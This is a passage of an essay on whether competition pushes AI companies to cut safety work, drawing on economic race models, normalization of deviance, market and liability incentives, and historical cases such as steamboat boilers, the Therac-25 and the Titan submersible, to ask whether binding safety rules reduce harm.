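These results rest on strong assumptions. There is one finish line, the highest score wins for certain, and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, a disaster hurts every firm equally. A 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, attacks the certain win. When two teams are level, a minute cut in safety captures the whole prize, so cutting always pays. If a cut only improves a team's odds, it may not. The post works out that a team should cut safety only if

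(relative fall in the chance of a safe AI) / (relative rise in the chance of winning) < share of the value lost if the rival wins

For example, a cut might reduce the chance of a safe AI by a twentieth and raise the chance of winning by a tenth. The ratio is one half, so the cut benefits only a team that would lose more than half of what it hopes for if its rival won. Bitter enemies fit that condition better than two companies that would both sell a useful product.

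Other replies ask when a race needs a rule at all. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race in which careless firms move s times as fast as careful ones but risk a setback with probability r. When the big prize is close, they find three zones:

- If r is below 1 − 1/s, speed is worth the risk, and a rule would hold back useful work.
- If r is above 1 − 1/(3s), the firms choose safety unprompted.
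- Between the two, the firms would do better if all were careful, but they drift towards carelessness. Only here does a rule help.

For firms that become 50% faster by being careless, the middle zone runs from a 33% to a 78% risk. But Han and colleagues measure welfare by the racers' own payoffs. Counting the harm to everyone else would widen the range in which a rule is worth having.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that competition can push companies to release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but can also make them wait too long so that they can learn from a rival's release.

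### Does a shared disaster restrain anyone?

Economists' models differ on whether a company would slow down if an accident could destroy it along with everyone else. This is mostly because they also differ on whether one firm's restraint changes what its rival does.

If a firm expects its rival to keep racing whatever it does, it faces the risk of catastrophe either way, so that risk doesn't affect its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when coming second is damaging, the players in its model race however large the catastrophe would be. A working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, finds that a market can become so crowded that firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*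 that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to win.

Restraint becomes possible when firms can see and respond to each other's moves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If either firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing cannot last because each firm would rather slow down. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is harder if firms can temporarily hide their latest systems, because a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

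That reverses the earlier finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous. The teams in Armstrong's model choose a safety level once and can't react, whereas real companies can revise their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to ordinary competition. But transparency isn't always good. Fudenberg and Koh also find, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), that faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

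Some companies' calls for common rules make sense because a firm may want a limit that binds everyone and still refuse to adopt it alone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives an illustrative example in which three labs are moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power that goes into research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost.

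Gan also models a rule that makes every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but leaves them free to race. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%, which suggests that a standard requiring safety work may achieve much less if it doesn't also slow the labs down. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a published scenario and then set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at that speed.

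There is a little evidence on whether people behave as the models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play a race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and paid more, but raised their risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

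The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players took about as many unsafe moves with a 60% maximum as with a 90% one, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. But players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage it, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and volunteers in a short game are a weak stand-in for corporate boards. Still, the results fit the idea that people respond more to their rival than to the danger.

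### Drift without a decision

In all these models, somebody weighs the safety work and decides to cut it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found something different when she studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets to keep hot gas in. Engineers had seen the gas erode O-rings on earlier flights and had openly recorded it. On the night of 27 January 1986, with a freezing morning forecast, engineers from the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol argued on a conference call that the seals might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. The next day, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

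In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the Challenger launch were competent and sincerely thought it was safe. Each time a shuttle returned with eroded seals, the erosion looked more like a normal feature of flight and less like a warning. Schedule pressure also reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had once needed to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 those urging caution had to show that it was unsafe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this account with what scholars call the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which managers gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

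The shuttle programme's record of safe flights was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight, and 24 flights without a loss establish with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 12% per flight.

Drift can also lead a firm to drop safety work it used to think worthwhile. Suppose a firm in the two-firm game does the work because it rightly expects to lose 8 by skipping it. After several years without an accident, its managers come to think the loss would be only 6. Skipping the work now appears to gain the firm 1, although the danger hasn't changed.

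### Are AI companies drifting?

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms behind normalization of deviance are now operating in AI companies. They draw on the Challenger disaster, the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Competition between companies and between the United States and China creates production pressure. An evaluation that might delay a release becomes an obstacle, and the person asking for more time has to justify it. Success then provides false assurance. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible disaster, both the model and the tests seem sound, even if the tests never covered the dangerous behaviour.

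Information can also get lost without anyone concealing it, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. At Three Mile Island, operators had learned to work around small faults informally, so people with the authority to act never saw the pattern. In an AI company, the safety team, the product team and the executives may also work from different information. Finally, outside oversight weakens or never develops. AI companies largely write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, and only they have much of the expertise needed to check them.

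This last point seems the best supported, since anyone can see who writes the policies. The others need evidence from inside the companies, and Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no conclusive evidence. A complete record of drift usually becomes available only after a disaster, when investigators examine the company's files. Until then, it is hard to tell whether a company that relaxes a safety policy is drifting or has learned that the policy was unnecessary.

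Their three cases are also all well-investigated disasters, which can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. Many organisations must have tight schedules, clean records and layers of management without ever causing a disaster. Nobody can measure an AI model's drift from safe behaviour as directly as engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring. AI companies also employ many people who study these dangers, which NASA and Boeing did not do to the same degree. Barkett and colleagues reply that knowing about a risk doesn't protect an organisation whose structure stays the same, but they concede that this is hard to verify.

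In one proposed test, researchers could collect every revision of the companies' safety policies and compare the dates with those of other events. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety findings, and danger thresholds should become stronger or better qualified. If they are drifting, the policies should loosen after rivals act.

A binding standard can help against drift by setting a baseline that the company can't quietly change. A team that had to show an outside assessor why eroded seals were acceptable would at least have to reconsider whether they were. But Barkett and colleagues warn that people drift even while following the rules, so adding more rules probably won't be enough. They recommend letting safety staff stop a release without being overruled by the managers responsible for shipping it.

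### What protects safety without a mandate?

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces already make them pay for much of the harm they cause. AI developers have the same kinds of incentives, but weaker ones.

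Business customers put pressure on developers to invest in safety when accidents cost those businesses money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies, such as travel agencies, that rent the same AI model for their chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice to an agency's customers damages the agency's reputation, so the agencies have reason to pay for extra safety training. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. The supplier of the AI model may still invest too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes.

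Customers also have to know what they are buying. Passengers can't inspect an aircraft's software, and most buyers of AI can't inspect theirs either. The Civitas Institute, which is more hopeful about competition, also says consumers must be informed, and argues that companies and researchers are publishing more than they used to. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that demand for safety may also depend on how an AI company makes its money. A hospital paying for a diagnostic tool will probably ask about its errors, while someone using a free image generator may not care whether it harms other people.

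Concern for reputation works best at preventing failures that are frequent, visible and easy to trace, and does little to prevent rare ones. If skipping a test raises the chance of a serious accident from 0.1% to 1% a year, the firm still has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one.

Liability can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, which pressure from customers and concern for reputation mostly don't, but a company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it can't pay for the damage it causes. Suppose skipping the work brings a 1% chance of an accident that does 2,000 of damage, and the firm is worth 300. The expected damage is 20, but the firm's own expected loss is only 1% of 300, or 3. In the two-firm game, that loss has to exceed 7 for the firm to do the work, and no court award can raise it that high. Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can't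 Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that AI companies will discount the risk of a catastrophe for this reason. A penalty for skipping the work itself avoids much of the problem, because it can be small enough for the firm to pay and can be imposed before any accident happens.

In principle, insurance could replace the risk of a rare, disastrous loss with a yearly premium that falls when a company takes more care. But the insurer has to be able to judge that care and cover the loss. Thomas notes that the whole pool of private American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and that the government has to provide further cover above that. Cyber insurers struggled for decades because data on attacks were secret and soon out of date. They have recently reduced their customers' losses, mainly by insisting on familiar precautions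 such as prompt software updates. Insurance can evidently end practices that everyone recognises as bad, but it helps less where nobody yet knows what good practice is.

People inside a company may refuse to cut corners. Askell and colleagues call the purely profit-driven firm a worst case, since employees and investors often care about the harm a product might do. In the two-firm game, a firm would have to value acting on conscience at more than 4 to change its choice. If only one firm does so, it still ends up with −2 while its careless rival gets 7. Professional norms give some support to people who refuse to cut corners, but only where the profession agrees on what the job requires, and those norms can drift.

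Industries sometimes try to strengthen their norms by policing themselves. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes: the chemical industry's Responsible Care and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Most observers consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One possible reason is that it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose penalties.

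## What happened in other industries before standards were binding?

American steamboats, a Canadian radiation machine and the submersible Titan killed people after someone left out a safeguard that engineers already knew about. The law failed in a different way each time. It required steamboat owners to have their boilers inspected but didn't specify a test. Makers of radiation machines had no binding rules for checking software. The company behind the Titan was subject to a binding inspection rule but evaded it.

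### Steam boilers

A boiler bursts when the steam pressure rises too high, when rust or cracks have weakened the metal, or when the water falls so low that the fire overheats the exposed metal. Engineers knew the main defences by the 1810s: safety valves, pressure tests, and plugs of soft metal that melt when the water runs low. In 1817 a British parliamentary committee recommended that steamboats carry two safety valves, one of them out of reach of the crew, who might otherwise hold it shut to go faster.

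American lawmakers were slower to act. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, a state legislature ignored an early city panel's recommendations. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826 and other western states followed, but their laws covered only travel within each state.

Congress passed a national law in 1838, a few months after the steamboat Moselle blew up at Cincinnati and killed more than 100 people. Owners now had to have their boilers inspected every six months and pay the inspector's fee. The text of the Act, on GovInfo, barred anyone with an interest in making boilers from serving as an inspector, and required inspectors to act "when called upon for that purpose". The law was binding, but it contained hardly any standard. It did not specify how to inspect a boiler, and it set no pressure test, minimum plate thickness or maximum pressure.

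By 1848 the US Patent Office had counted 233 steamboat explosions since 1816, which killed about 2,560 people. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* attributes more than 700 further deaths to seven explosions in the eight months before Congress tried again to regulate steamboats.

The 1852 law had numbers in it. A new boiler 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch iron, could run at no more than 110 pounds per square inch. The stress in the wall of a cylinder is roughly pressure times radius divided by thickness, which here gives

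110 × 21 / 0.25 = 9,240 pounds per square inch

The inspectors were now federal officials, and they also licensed the engineers. To test a boiler, they filled it with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. Good boiler iron could bear more than five times the working limit, although the riveted seams were weaker.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical history, finds that the 1852 law cut explosions sharply at first and that the 1838 law did not. Both laws covered the same trade on the same rivers, so this is fairly good evidence that the content of a binding rule matters. But the study also finds that boilers had been getting safer per person-mile from the beginning, and that federal research on boilers may have helped more than the rules did.

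Some of what the new inspectors required worked badly. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how working engineers revolted against the Evans safety guard, a patented device that the Treasury Department had introduced on the boats. Bernhardt considers the guard a failure.

The law also didn't stop the worst American steamboat disaster. In April 1865 the Sultana stopped at Vicksburg with a leaking boiler. A mechanic wanted to replace the damaged plates, which would have taken days. The captain was keen to be paid for carrying freed Union prisoners and persuaded him to rivet on a thin patch instead. The boat could legally carry 376 people and left with more than 2,000. Its boilers exploded a few days later and more than 1,100 people died. Design World partly blames the overloading, which made the boat sway so that water sloshed onto hot spots inside the boilers and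 caused surges of pressure. Rules already existed for both the boilers and the passenger numbers, but nobody enforced them between inspections.

The federal law didn't cover factory boilers on land. On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. The boiler had a lap seam, in which one edge of the plate overlaps the other and rivets hold them together. A shell joined like this isn't quite round, so it flexes each time the pressure changes, and a crack can grow under the overlap where no inspector can see it. Boilermakers already had a better but more expensive joint, in which the edges meet and riveted straps cover them on both sides.

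Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907, and other states began to write their own rules. Manufacturers then faced different rules in each state, which gave them a reason to want a common code. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) finished its boiler code in 1914. It was a private document that became binding as states wrote it into law.

The ASME code would have kept a boiler like Grover's out of a new factory, because it required the strapped joint on the lengthwise seams of any shell more than 36 inches across. But it allowed many lap-seam boilers already in use to keep running until they were 20 years old, so a binding code might not have removed Grover's boiler in time.

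Around 1910, North America had some 1,300 to 1,400 boiler explosions a year. They became rare over the following decades, even though boilers ran at much higher pressures. It is unknown how much of the improvement came from the boiler code, because steel, welding and insurers' inspections improved over the same period, and the early counts included both cracked castings and explosions that destroyed factories.

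### A radiation machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it used an electron beam with about a hundred times the current used for electron treatment. A turntable held a metal target and a filter between that beam and the patient. If the high-current beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous overdose.

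On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks blocked the beam when the settings didn't match. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left several of these out of the Therac-25. Leveson, a software safety researcher, writes that AECL decided to rely on the computer's ability to control the hardware instead of duplicating all the existing safety mechanisms. It also reused software from earlier machines. AECL's 1983 safety analysis largely ignored programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, with no apparent basis.

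Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine massively overdosed six people, as Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, established. At least three of them died from it. AECL explained away one report after another:

- **Marietta, Georgia, June 1985.** The hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could fire an electron beam without spreading it out. AECL's engineers said it couldn't.
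- **Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985.** AECL couldn't reproduce the fault, blamed a switch on the turntable, and claimed that its modification made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.
- **Yakima, Washington, December 1985.** AECL told the hospital that its machine could not have caused the patient's burns. Leveson and Turner note that this machine had already received the modification that followed the Hamilton overdose.
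- **Tyler, Texas, March 1986.** AECL's engineers suggested that the patient had suffered an electric shock. The hospital found no electrical fault, put the machine back into service, and overdosed a second patient three weeks later.

Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist at Tyler, then worked with the machine's operator until they could reproduce the fault. She had typed the code for X-rays, noticed the mistake and corrected it to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software missed the correction and left the current at X-ray strength, but moved the turntable to the electron position.

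A different bug caused the last overdose, at Yakima in January 1987. The software added one to a counter on each pass through a routine and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check.

The Therac-20 had the same typing bug as the Therac-25, but it only blew fuses and hurt nobody because the machine's interlocks cut the beam. The bug killed patients on the Therac-25, which lacked those interlocks. This is unusually direct evidence that the safeguard worked.

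American law barely addressed any of this before the accidents. The FDA let the Therac-25 onto the market as equivalent to earlier machines, without examining its software. Manufacturers had to report serious injuries but hospitals did not have to, so users were slow to learn of each other's accidents. Once the FDA understood the problem, it declared the machine defective and pressed AECL through several rounds of corrections. In February 1987 AECL announced changes that included a hardware circuit to stop the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level. Leveson and Turner describe this as independent protection against a wide range of hardware and software faults, which is roughly what the old interlocks had provided.

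In 1990, Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries from medical devices. FDA rules in force since 1997 require manufacturers to control and document design, including software design. IEC 62304, the main international standard for medical device software, followed in 2006. It requires developers to grade software by the harm it could do, analyse how it could contribute to a hazard, assess any reused software, and investigate reported problems. The first edition required developers to assume a 100% probability of software failure when grading, so an estimate like AECL's one in 100 billion would not have been acceptable.

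A binding rule of this kind might still have missed the typing bug, which appeared only when an experienced operator worked fast. But it would have forced AECL to explain what would protect the patient if the software failed, and AECL had no good answer after it removed the interlocks. Leveson and Turner add that coding errors rarely cause computer-related accidents and that most of these accidents come from mistakes in the requirements. A rule that dealt only with code would miss those mistakes.

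Later standards haven't restored all the old caution. *The Therac-25*, Leveson's look back after 30 years, reports that where manufacturers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Leveson's *Medical Devices* explains that some information about how AECL developed and managed the Therac-25's software is missing because nobody ever officially investigated the accidents.

### The Titan submersible

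OceanGate, a company in Washington State, built the Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, 3,840 metres down. Its hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium domes, which was lighter and held more people than the spherical steel or titanium hull that deep submersibles usually have. The Titan imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush.

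OceanGate planned to have a ship classification society class the Titan but gave up in 2018. Former staff told investigators that Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive, thought classing would take too long, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). OceanGate then tested the hull without outside review.

| When | What OceanGate tested | Result |
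|---|---|---|
| 2016 | One-third-scale model with titanium domes | Imploded at about 4,200 metres |
| 2018–2019 | First full-size hull | Cracked after 48 dives |
| July 2020 | Model in a new type of carbon fibre | Imploded at 2,800 metres |
| August 2020 | Second model in the new fibre | Testers stopped at 2,500 metres because it was about to fail |
| Early 2021 | Second full-size hull, made of five bonded layers | Survived the pressure of 4,200 metres |

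OceanGate blamed wrinkles in the fibre for the 2020 failures. It switched to curing the hull one layer at a time and bonding the layers together, but never tested a model built this way to failure. The NTSB later found voids in the glue between layers and wrinkles that had been ground flat.

The hull's one pressure test went only 9% deeper than the Titanic wreck, whereas a European brewery's gas tank must survive a test at 43% above its maximum pressure. One test also couldn't show the hull's lifespan, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* concludes that OceanGate didn't know how long the hull would survive repeated dives.

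OceanGate relied instead on sensors that detected the sound of cracking and measured strain. It set the alarm levels using earlier hulls that it had made differently. In July 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang as the Titan came up from its 80th dive, and the strain readings changed from then on. OceanGate plotted the readings against time, which hid the change that the NTSB later saw by plotting them against depth, a standard method. Rush told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." The Titan made three more dives that month and spent much of the winter uncovered in a Newfoundland car park. It imploded on its next deep dive.

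Many people had objected. In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations reported visible flaws in the first hull, and the company fired him within days. He complained to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, but dropped the complaint after OceanGate sued him. That spring, members of the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, drafted a letter warning that the "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. The society never formally sent it because its board thought the letter was outside its by-laws, but Rush saw a draft. Rob McCallum, who runs an expedition company, also warned him. In emails reported by Fortune (2023), Rush replied that he was tired of people in the industry using "a safety argument to stop innovation".

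In April 2019, an experienced submersible pilot joined a test dive of OceanGate's Titan and heard noises like gunshots from one part of its first hull. He told Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive, that this part might be breaking down. The director of engineering refused to approve that summer's Titanic trip. A colleague then found a crack in the hull, and OceanGate fired the director in July.

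In a blog post, OceanGate (2019) argued for avoiding classification. The company said that classification societies were willing to consider new designs, but that approval could take years because no standards existed for them, and that explaining every innovation to outsiders before real-world testing was "anathema to rapid innovation". It also argued that operator error causes the vast majority of marine accidents, in a passage of the post quoted by Courthouse News.

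Part of this was true. The NTSB knew of no recognised standard for carbon-fibre submersible hulls, and a classification society that surveys a vessel once a year can't supervise every dive. But skipping classification saved OceanGate little time, since the first hull cracked and no customers reached the Titanic until 2021. Patrick Lahey, who heads the submarine maker Triton, told a congressional committee that DNV's engineers had helped his company's work on a submersible that can reach the deepest point in the ocean. It had made more than 100 dives below 6,000 metres by the time he testified. Lahey sells classed submersibles, and this one has a titanium hull, so the example doesn't show how long DNV would have needed to approve carbon fibre. A society might well have refused, but in either case it would have wanted the tests that OceanGate skipped.

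The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concludes that American law already required an inspection of any submersible carrying even one paying passenger, which makes it harder to identify a missing rule in the Titan case. OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists" and never registered the Titan anywhere. It asked about registering in the Bahamas but dropped the idea after learning that the country required classification. When an employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned that the trips would be illegal, Rush said he would buy a congressman if the Coast Guard ever confronted him.

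The two American inquiries differ on where the hull failed. The Coast Guard suspects the glued joint at the front or the carbon fibre near it, while the NTSB thinks layers of the hull had already separated and then buckled. Both agencies name OceanGate's engineering as the main cause and weak regulation as a contributing one. The Coast Guard's guidance on submersibles dated from 1993, and the international guidelines are voluntary. OSHA didn't investigate the 2018 complaint promptly or coordinate with the Coast Guard, which the board calls a missed chance to intervene early. Canadian officials knew the Titan was sailing from St. John's but didn't know it was unregistered, and they never inspected it.

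So a binding rule would probably have caught the fault if anyone had enforced it. But industry leaders told the board that the Coast Guard's guidance, which limited inspected passenger submersibles to 150 feet, held back legitimate operators and may have tempted others to work outside the law. The board recommends updating that guidance and requiring nearly all American submersibles to meet the standards of a recognised classification society.

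### Why disasters are a biased sample

These cases are well documented because people died, which led to inquiries. There is no inquiry when a company voluntarily tests a hull, finds a crack and scraps the design.

In a hypothetical industry of 100 unregulated firms, 90 are careful, each with a 0.1% chance of a disaster, and 10 are careless, each with a 10% chance. The expected number of disasters is 0.09 among the careful firms and one among the careless ones. About 92% of disaster inquiries would therefore find a careless firm, although 90% of the firms are careful. Each inquiry may be right about its own disaster, but together they would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how firms behave without a rule. A rule would also impose costs on all 100 firms to change the behavior of 10.

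Warnings are subject to the same bias. After a disaster, investigators search the company's files and find that an engineer objected. They don't search the files of projects that went well, so nobody knows how often similar objections turn out to be wrong.

Most operators of deep-diving submersibles followed voluntary safety standards, although those standards failed in the case of the Titan. The NTSB reports that the deepest-rated submersibles are all classed or meet US Navy standards. *Pressure Hull Requirements for Passenger Submersibles*, a presentation by the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), says that ABS alone has classed around 100 submersibles since the 1960s. The Coast Guard credits the industry's established practices with a strong safety record, and the trade magazine Dockwalk describes safe dives as the norm. That record isn't entirely due to voluntary restraint, because countries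 such as the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Japan require classification, which left some operators no choice.

We can learn more from comparisons than from single disasters. The Therac-20 shows what happened when a machine with the same bug had a working interlock, and the steamboat data include the boats that didn't explode. Statistical studies of whole industries extend that approach. The Titan inquiries can't provide such a comparison, but they show in detail how one determined company bypassed the voluntary checks that most of its competitors accepted.

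## Do binding safety rules measurably reduce harm?

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection, which gave researchers something close to a clinical trial of enforcement. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected ones in the same industries and regions. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the uninspected ones, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%.

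The lottery matters because inspectors normally go where workers have recently complained or had an accident. Inspections can look useless because these workplaces have more injuries than most, or effective because their injury rates tend to drop back after a bad year even without a visit. The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the injury logs that firms keep for the regulator, because inspectors push firms to keep fuller logs, which can make a visit appear to cause injuries.

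The researchers found no harm to business, but the evidence is stronger for employment than for sales. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the uninspected ones. Levine (2012) gave the ranges of uncertainty in testimony to Congress. The range for employment ran from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise, which makes large job losses unlikely. The range for sales was wider, from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise, so inspections could have reduced sales by several percent without the study detecting it.

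The injury estimate is imprecise too, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 18%. The study also wasn't quite a true trial, because the researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw but not picked, so they had to choose similar firms themselves. The Department of Labor therefore rates the causal evidence as moderate in its review of the paper. A critic quoted in *OSHA's Safety Tests Protect Workers at Little Cost* (Reinberg, 2012) objected that a sample of high-risk firms can't justify inspecting safer ones. Levine likewise warned that the results might not hold elsewhere.

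The same three researchers then studied a national programme in which the federal agency, OSHA, used a lottery to choose which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. This time they knew which workplaces the lottery had not chosen. The sample contained 13,251 workplaces, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures. Serious injuries fell by 3% at the chosen workplaces over the inspection year and the next three. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

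That 3% understates the effect of an inspection, because a fifth of the workplaces chosen for inspection never got one and about a quarter of those not chosen did. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that an actual inspection reduces serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years. The 9% should be treated with some caution, because the researchers had committed in advance to the analysis that produced the 3%. Even on Arnold Ventures' conservative estimate of 0.8 injuries avoided per inspection, OSHA spent only about $4,250 per injury avoided, not counting what employers spent on repairs.

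Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied the same programme without using the lottery. OSHA gave inspection priority to workplaces whose injury rate exceeded a cutoff, so Li and Singleton compared workplaces just above the cutoff with those just below. An inspection cut one broad measure of injuries by about 20% in the following year, but they found no effect on other measures or in later years. Employers reported the data themselves.

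All the workplaces in these studies had to obey the same rules, whether or not they were inspected, so the studies measure how much inspections add to a binding rule. They may understate this effect, since the threat of an inspection can make uninspected firms more careful. But that threat is weak, because OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*).

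### Counting the lives that car standards saved

Vehicle standards apply to every new car, so researchers have no exempt cars for comparison and must estimate how many people would have died without the standards. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), written for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, estimates that safety technologies linked to federal standards saved more than 860,000 lives from 1968 to 2019.

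The estimate works backwards from actual deaths. Suppose a device cuts the risk of dying in a crash by 40%, and 600 people died in crashes in cars that had it. Without the device, 600 / (1 − 0.4) = 1,000 people would have died, so the device saved 400. The researchers repeat this calculation for each technology and each year, using NHTSA's evaluations of its performance on the road. By 2014 the agency had evaluated virtually every life-saving technology introduced since about 1960, according to Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*.

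Simons and colleagues credit the standards with 552,174 of the lives saved, or 64%, because car makers fitted some of the equipment voluntarily. They take the share of new cars that had a device just before NHTSA proposed to require it, and treat that share as voluntary in every later year. If 30% of new cars had the device at that point and all of them have it now, they credit the standard with the other 70%. But in its press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, NHTSA credits the standards with all 860,000.

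Even the 64% is probably too high in some cases, because voluntary adoption would have continued after a rule was proposed. Electronic stability control, which helps drivers keep control in a skid, went from 17% of new pickups, vans and SUVs in 2004 to 49% in 2007, though it became compulsory only for 2012 models. But manufacturers may also have fitted some devices early because they expected a rule, and the method counts those as voluntary. Seat belt use also rose, from less than 15% of people in 1983 to more than 80% by 2007, so some of the gain came from efforts to change drivers' habits.

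The standards would still look worthwhile if the estimate of lives saved were far too high. Simons and colleagues put the cost attributable to the standards at $586 billion in 2019 dollars, or about $1.1 million for each life credited to them, ignoring the injuries they prevented. If the true number of lives were only a quarter as large, the cost would be about $4.2 million per life, still below the $11.3 million at which the report values a life.

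### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks. The first federal rules required seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and other features. He estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate and found no benefit, as he recalls in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016). By this account, the features protected people inside cars, but riskier driving killed more people outside them.

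NHTSA's method would miss much of this effect, because for devices such as seat belts it takes the number of crashes as given. But to cancel out the benefit of a device that cuts the risk of death in a crash by 40%, drivers would need to have 67% more crashes of the same kind, or somewhat fewer if the extra crashes also killed more pedestrians.

Other researchers soon challenged the statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed the equations and found them unstable. This matters because the whole result depends on predicting how many people would have died without the rules. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting but concluded that the engineering gains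 were much larger.

The idea of offsetting has survived in a weaker form. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests have found some offsetting, but mainly in national or state totals, which can't show how individual drivers respond. Their own study of individual drivers found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. Some offsetting therefore seems likely, and it probably varies by device, but complete offsetting across all the standards is hard to reconcile with the later re-estimates.

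### A code without outside checks

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a detailed standard but did not generally require independent certification until 2005. The industry's main trade association launched the programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt its six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

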